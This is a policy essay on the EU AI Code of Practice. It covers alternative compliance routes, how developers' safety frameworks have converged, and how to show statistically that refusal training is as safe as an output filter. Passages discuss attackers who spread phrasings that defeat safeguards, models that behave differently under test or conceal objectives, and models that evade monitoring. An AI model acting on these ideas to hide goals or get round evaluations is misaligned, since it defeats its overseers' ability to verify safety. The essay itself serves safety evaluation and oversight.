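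Some evidence also suggests that the cost of proof matters. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the FDA lowered its approval requirements for some established types of medical device but not others. The number and quality of new technologies rose in the affected types, especially among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation. This is what the model predicts when P falls, since a fixed cost is a greater burden for a small firm. But a higher-quality invention is not necessarily safer, and lowering requirements can also reduce the chance of catching a bad device.

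No study appears to compare how often firms seek alternatives across different industries, and figures from single fields vary widely. In the latest British review, 39 of 100 listed companies disclosed a departure from the governance code, which required only a written explanation. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks studied by Behn and colleagues had adopted their own risk models, which required far more proof. The extra proof required probably explains part of the difference, although large banks also had much more to gain than small ones.

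### Why it can pay to go second

The inventor of a new method often pays for proof that competitors can then use. Slower approval is part of that cost. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first firm with a new kind of high-risk medical device in the United States spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in the approval process than the next firm. She roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs upwards of 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

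Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. An earlier conference version, also called *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, used approvals from 1977 to 2007 and attributed much of the delay to uncertainty about procedure. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40% when it became clearer what an application should contain. The pioneer had apparently spent much of those seven months helping the FDA work out what to ask. A developer that sends the AI Office the first gap analysis for a new kind of safeguard may also face a delay while the office works out what to ask.

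Suppose that five developers in the model would each save €4 million in total, before the cost of proof, by replacing two-person approval with the better method. If proof costs €5 million, Norvale won't pay for it alone, because it would lose €1 million. If all five shared the cost, each would pay €1 million and end up €3 million better off. Waiting can be attractive even when going first is profitable. If proof costs €3 million, Norvale gains €1 million by going first, but €3.5 million if a rival goes first and Norvale can rely on the rival's evidence for €500,000. All five may therefore wait and keep using the worse method.

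Publishing what the regulator accepted makes it easier for other firms to follow, so good methods spread faster once one firm has proved them. But publication alone also gives firms more reason to wait for someone else to go first. To avoid helping thieves, the AI Office could publish only the kind of test it found convincing and the result it required, without naming the developer or describing its network. If Stern is right about what takes up the time, this is also the most useful part of the first firm's evidence.

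Sharing the cost of testing deals with the pioneer's loss directly. Developers could pay jointly for a trial through an industry body, or a public laboratory could run it. But if every developer has paid for the trial and hopes to save money, nobody in the industry has much reason to look for flaws. An independent tester should therefore design the trial, and the developers should agree to publish a failure. A supplier could also prove the method and recover the cost from its customers, as makers of methane sensors can. For example, a security company could have a traffic-limiting device tested once and sell it to all five developers.

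Adding a proven method to the code spares later users from having to prove it again. The Code's recital (f) suggests this approach but offers no reward to the firm that first proves a method, and a review every two years is slow for this industry. The regulator also has to watch for a developer that wants its own method in the code because rivals would find it expensive. Adding the method as an option would avoid this problem, since rivals could keep using the old one.

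Help can also go to firms that follow the recognised route. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has released its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) into the public domain, so any developer can copy it. The framework draws mainly on the EU's Code. A template like this lowers the cost of following the Code, which is useful for a small company. In the model, though, lowering this cost (C) also reduces the saving from an alternative, so firms depart from the Code less often.

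### Have developers' frameworks converged on the Code?

If following the Code is usually the easiest route, developers' safety frameworks should become more alike where the Code is specific, but can still differ where it leaves the choice to the developer. Frameworks published in 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern fairly well, though the cause is somewhat uncertain.

When the Code appeared in July 2025, Papadatos observed that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four of the risks that signatories must assess. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication during 2025. Meta's April 2026 framework does cover loss of control, although Meta refused to sign the Code.

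The overlap was still partial at the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve include safeguards for models in use and eleven include security for model weights, but only eight include conditions for halting development. In METR's list of the risks each framework covers, only Google DeepMind's addresses all four of the Code's subjects, if "misalignment" counts as loss of control. Companies also define their danger levels differently. Most describe in words what a model would have to be able to do, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

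The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The Code requires measurable risk tiers but lets each signatory choose where to set them, so some of these differences can remain even among signatories that fully comply.

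The Code may not be the cause of the similarities. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than a year before the Code was finished, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and California's SB 53 also requires frameworks. CSIS found that nearly all the regimes it compared also call for security measures such as protecting model weights. A developer could have written much the same document to comply with SB 53, or after reading its competitors' frameworks. Meta's addition of loss of control is especially hard to attribute to the Code, because SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developers.

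In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where they scored 75% and 20%.

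All of those better practices were already in a competitor's published framework, so developers did not have to invent them and could see that at least one company considered them workable. Publication had evidently not been enough to spread them. The pioneer's problem doesn't explain this, because it concerns money-saving methods, which rivals are eager to copy once somebody has shown that they work. An independent risk officer or a firm promise to stop development costs money or restricts the developer, like the €12 million method that Norvale would never volunteer. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

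The scores are limited evidence because they count written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises, particularly where a broken promise can lead to a fine. The frameworks also date from before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, and the versions that signatories give the AI Office may be stricter than those on their websites. The AI Office could answer part of the question without revealing any secrets by publishing the number of substitute measures that developers reported each year, the number it rejected and the number that other developers later adopted. Outsiders could then begin to see which methods the choice of routes was bringing in.

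## Whether equivalent safety can be shown for a frontier AI model

The number of substitutes the AI Office accepts will mean little unless the Office has good evidence for accepting them. A developer can usually prove that it followed a procedure. With enough testing, it can also show that two safeguards perform about equally well on a test. It is much harder to show that they leave the same risk of catastrophe, and for now a developer can only argue this from several kinds of incomplete evidence.

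### Procedure, test result and remaining risk

Safeguards against misuse are harder to compare than measures like Norvale's traffic cap, whose main effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose a code requires a filter, a separate AI model that reads every answer and blocks instructions for making biological weapons. The filter slows every reply, so Norvale wants to replace it with extra training that teaches its main model to refuse requests for such instructions. (The EU's Code lists both methods as examples and requires neither.) Norvale might claim that it follows the same procedure, or that its method achieves the same test result or leaves the same real-world risk.

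An official can check a claim about procedure from logs, dates and signatures. But a substitute is by definition a different procedure, so Norvale could make this kind of claim only about the surrounding routines, such as a weekly review of suspicious accounts. Showing that it followed those routines wouldn't prove that they work.

To claim the same test result, Norvale has to put each safeguard on its own copy of the model, with no other protection, and send both copies the same dangerous requests. This claim is harder to support because results vary by chance and depend on the testers' skill. The European Commission's Code requires signatories' tests to be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. Its examples of how to show accuracy include large enough samples and measures of statistical power, but it sets no figures.

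A claim about real-world risk also depends on how many people will attempt misuse, how skilled they are, whether the model's answers would help them and what other obstacles they face. The test measures none of these. Two safeguards that each fail on 1% of requests can leave very different risks if one lets through facts from a school textbook and the other lets through help with the step that most amateurs get wrong.

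### How many attempts a comparison takes

A small test can make almost any two safeguards look equivalent. If Norvale sends 200 requests to each copy, and the filter fails twice and the training fails four times, the difference is not statistically significant. But the training's failure rate could still be about three percentage points higher, or four times the filter's.

A regulator should therefore decide in advance how much worse a substitute may be. Suppose the filter fails on 1% of attempts and the regulator will accept a substitute that is less than half a percentage point worse. It wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a method that is worse than this, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is exactly as good as the filter. The number of attempts needed for each safeguard is

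n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 4,900.

The first two numbers are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point would quadruple the number of attempts needed. Even half a point is fairly generous, since it would allow up to 15,000 of a million dangerous requests to succeed instead of 10,000.

The number also depends on how good the substitute really is.

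| True failure rate of the substitute | Attempts per safeguard for an 80% chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2,250 |
| 1% | 4,900 |
| 1.25% | 22,000 |
| 1.5% or more | No number is enough |

A method better than the filter needs fewer than half as many attempts as one that only matches it. This kind of test therefore makes proof easiest for the methods a regulator would most like to see, which a written explanation may not do.

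These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Norvale could reach 4,900 by writing 100 versions of each of 49 requests, but a safeguard that blocks one version will often block the others. Even if the correlation between versions of the same request is only 0.1, the 4,900 attempts provide about as much information as 450 independent ones.

Testing each safeguard alone can also mislead. Suppose Norvale's model has already had some refusal training, which fails on 1% of dangerous requests, and the filter misses 1% of dangerous answers. If the two fail independently, only one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. The extra refusal training that would replace the filter might also fail on 1% of dangerous requests when Norvale tests it alone. But it may well fail on the same requests as the earlier training, and then nearly one in 100 would get through, almost 100 times as many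 as with the filter.

The regulator should therefore test the whole system as well, which takes more attempts because failures should be rarer. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, because (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰˙⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If they planned to tolerate one failure, they would need about 47,000. Even a system that fails only once in 100,000 attempts has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. If an expert takes five minutes to judge each answer, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours. An automated grader would be much cheaper, but the testers would first have to show that it rarely overlooks a dangerous answer.

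### Attackers who learn from refusals

All these calculations treat attempts as random draws from a fixed collection, but people who want to misuse a model read each refusal, change their approach and tell others what worked.

Suppose an odd phrasing of a request always defeats Norvale's safeguard, but only one in 100,000 random attempts would use it. There is a 74% chance that 30,000 random attempts would all miss it. Once somebody finds the phrasing and posts it online, the failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to nearly 100% among people who have read the post, even though the safeguard has not changed. A failure rate measured against one group of attackers may therefore not hold for a more determined group.

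A better test gives skilled teams equal time with each safeguard and compares how long they take to defeat it. The Code partly supports this approach by requiring signatories to test safety measures under adversarial pressure and to match the skill of likely attackers in drawing out a model's abilities. It also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.

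But each team may then count as only one observation, however many requests it sends. If ten independent teams all fail to defeat a safeguard, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of similar teams would succeed. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 teams, probably more than a regulator could find for a test involving biological weapons. The result would also soon be out of date as attackers acquired better tools.

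### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence about real-world risk comes from watching people attempt a harmless version of the dangerous task. The Frontier Model Forum describes such a test for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps with and without a model, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the Forum partly funded. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to use leading AI models, running without their usual safety classifiers, as well as the internet.

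Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI reducing novices' success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and they acknowledge that the trial was too small given how few people succeeded. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

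Gathering this evidence took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time, and comparing two safeguards would take far more. If about 6% of people succeeded under either safeguard, researchers would need about 1,740 people in each group to show that the substitute raised the success rate by less than two percentage points. That is roughly 23 times as many people as took part. The models would also be out of date before the results appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

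The trial is more useful as a check on quicker tests. The models had scored well on written biology questions, yet novices who used the models gained much less than the researchers and outside forecasters had expected. A regulator could sponsor such a trial every year or two to learn which quick tests predict real outcomes, then rely on those tests when judging a substitute.

### What behavioural tests cannot settle

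*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests that observe only a model's behaviour cannot verify some claims. It accepts such tests for narrow claims, such as that a model has a particular ability, but not for claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. Models may behave differently under test, and a model that concealed an objective throughout testing would produce the same results as one that had none.

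The legal half of their argument is weaker. They compared 21 laws and other governance documents but checked only four against the original texts. They say California dropped civil penalties when SB 53 replaced SB 1047, but SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million. The EU's Code also calls for signatories to show that risks are acceptable, which is a more modest claim than that a model has no hidden objectives.

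Their main point still matters for Norvale's substitution. The filter is a separate program, so it can block a dangerous answer even if the main model behaves differently than it did in testing. The extra training works only if the model keeps refusing in ordinary use. Equal test scores are therefore weaker evidence for the training than for the filter.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. In a pilot, a developer would supply three kinds:

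- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, for example to recognise a dangerous request
- an experiment that alters parts of that activity to find out which parts produce the refusal
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training

An independent verifier would reproduce the results on secure hardware, without being able to copy the weights, and publish its findings even if it couldn't reproduce them. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But they think only probes and smaller experiments, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, are feasible on secure hardware today, which excludes the largest models.

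They take seriously the objection that this could replace one kind of weak evidence with another that merely looks more scientific. A probe might give the right answers without detecting whatever makes the model refuse. They reply that three different kinds of evidence are less likely to all be wrong in the same way, and that if the pilot fails, governments should ask developers to prove less. That is sensible, but a regulator that must decide about Norvale's filter this year can't wait for the pilot.

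### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Safeguards at different companies are also hard to compare, because a safeguard that is adequate for a weak model may be inadequate for a strong one. A shared measure of ability would help regulators compare safeguards on similarly capable models. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and published the company's own figures.

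Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is called pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training.

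*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

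Davidmanheim objects that the companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and another into 130, and both give the whole passage the same probability. The second model's loss per token is 23% lower, although it predicts the passage no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. But Mowshowitz points out that differences in training data and methods also affect the scores (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). He still considers the measure highly useful, particularly for tracking one company's models over time.

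Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the drawbacks.

The most serious drawback is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and receives feedback. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. He argues too that a limit on pretraining would push developers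 towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3's loss was also roughly the same as GPT-4o's. A regulator that took equal loss as proof of similar ability would therefore have treated o3 as no more capable than GPT-4o, so equal loss would be a poor basis for the Code's shortcut for models that resemble older ones. In any case, perplexity measures a model's ability, so it cannot show whether Norvale's training stops as many dangerous answers as the filter did. It would work better as a trigger for new safety tests. A developer could be required to repeat its tests after a sharp fall in perplexity, including those that had justified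 a substitute, before anyone knew what new abilities the model had.

### Arguing for equivalence with a safety case

No single measurement is enough to show equivalent safety, so Norvale has to combine several. One way to do this is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It divides that main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Signatories to the Code already have a similar duty. In each Model Report, they must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

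Norvale's main claim would be that replacing the filter doesn't make its model more useful to someone building a biological weapon. The case might look like this:

| Norvale's claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The training covers every kind of misuse that the filter did | A list that outside biologists have checked | A kind of misuse nobody thought of |
| It fails less than half a percentage point more often | 4,900 attempts on each safeguard | Requests that resemble each other too closely |
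| Skilled attackers need at least as long to defeat it | Teams with equal time on each safeguard | Too few teams, or better tools next year |
| It doesn't weaken the system as a whole | 30,000 attempts on the whole system | A trick too rare for random attempts to find |
| Norvale would notice a failure and could restore the filter | Monitoring in use and a practice run | Misuse that looks like ordinary research |

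Setting out the argument like this shows an official which claim has the weakest support. It also lets Norvale answer a doubt about one claim without redoing the whole argument. For example, if the tests of the whole system are disappointing, Norvale could keep the filter for biology questions and remove it everywhere else.

Norvale could strengthen the case by running both safeguards together for a few months and recording every dangerous answer that the training failed to prevent but the filter blocked. If 1,000 dangerous requests arrived each month, five months would provide about as many attempts as the formal test, and they would come from real users. The method can't count requests that defeat both safeguards, but it would show how many dangerous answers would have reached users without the filter.

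Developers may object that this demands more proof for a substitute than anyone has produced for the recognised method. The objection is reasonable, because the Code's drafters did not have to show how often a filter fails before listing it. The fairest response is to run the same tests on both methods. If the filter fails on 3% of attempts, the regulator should reconsider the Code as well as Norvale's proposal.

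A sceptic might object instead that the company writing a safety case wants a favourable decision, and that a tidy argument can distract officials from what it omits, such as the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. The regulator can reduce this risk by having an independent team look for flaws in the argument. Pachocki wants developers to agree on norms for such reviews by the time they first use the next generation of models. An independent team may find a missing claim or a badly designed test, but it too can overlook a danger nobody has imagined.

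Regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on tests and safety arguments, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that engineers in those fields understand the possible failures better, and that physics or chemistry limits what can go wrong. AI models, unlike aircraft wings, also face people searching for a condition in which they will fail.

Even if nobody can prove that a substitute is equally safe in the real world, a regulator that refuses all substitutes would lock in recognised methods whose effect on real-world risk is just as uncertain. A better policy is to accept substitutes more readily when the developer can quickly reverse them. This would favour Norvale, which can turn its filter back on within hours if the training fails, over a developer that publishes its weights and cannot take them back.

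### Whether the AI Office can judge the evidence

Somebody still has to read the safety case and repeat some of the tests. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Suppose a full evaluation takes five people 20 working days for each of the Code's four main risks, or 400 days of work in total. If each of the 36 works 220 days a year, the unit has enough time for about 20 evaluations a year. It could do far fewer if, as seems likely, its staff also have to read reports and answer developers' questions. Expertise may be an even tighter limit, because a specialist in network security cannot fill in for a virologist.

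The Office can do more by checking samples of developers' work. Signatories must include in the Model Report at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Five is too few to catch careless grading. If Norvale had wrongly graded 10% of the answers, there would be a 59% chance that all five examples were graded correctly. With 30 examples, that chance falls to 4%, and an official could read all 30 in an afternoon.

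The AI Act also gives the Office access to outside expertise. Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has is not enough. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, including members of the scientific panel that the Act sets up to advise the AI Office. The panel can also alert the Office to a model it suspects of posing a specific risk. The Office could use these powers to have Norvale's filter and training tested side by side without keeping every specialist on permanent staff.

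Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model closely resembles an older one. If a signatory searches early and cannot find anyone qualified, it may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter in practice because there are few evaluators. Seth and Sankarapu name four leading organisations and note that they are largely American and British.

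Evaluators also need enough access to do the job. The Code entitles them to adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Embedded evaluators could watch a safeguard in daily use and notice, for instance, that engineers often switch it off. But the arrangement is voluntary, so a regulator could not count on every developer to adopt it.

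The testers should not know which safeguard the developer hopes to keep. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues did not let the assessors know which participants had used AI. An evaluator could similarly mix the answers from both copies of Norvale's model and have experts grade them without knowing which safeguard had let each answer through.
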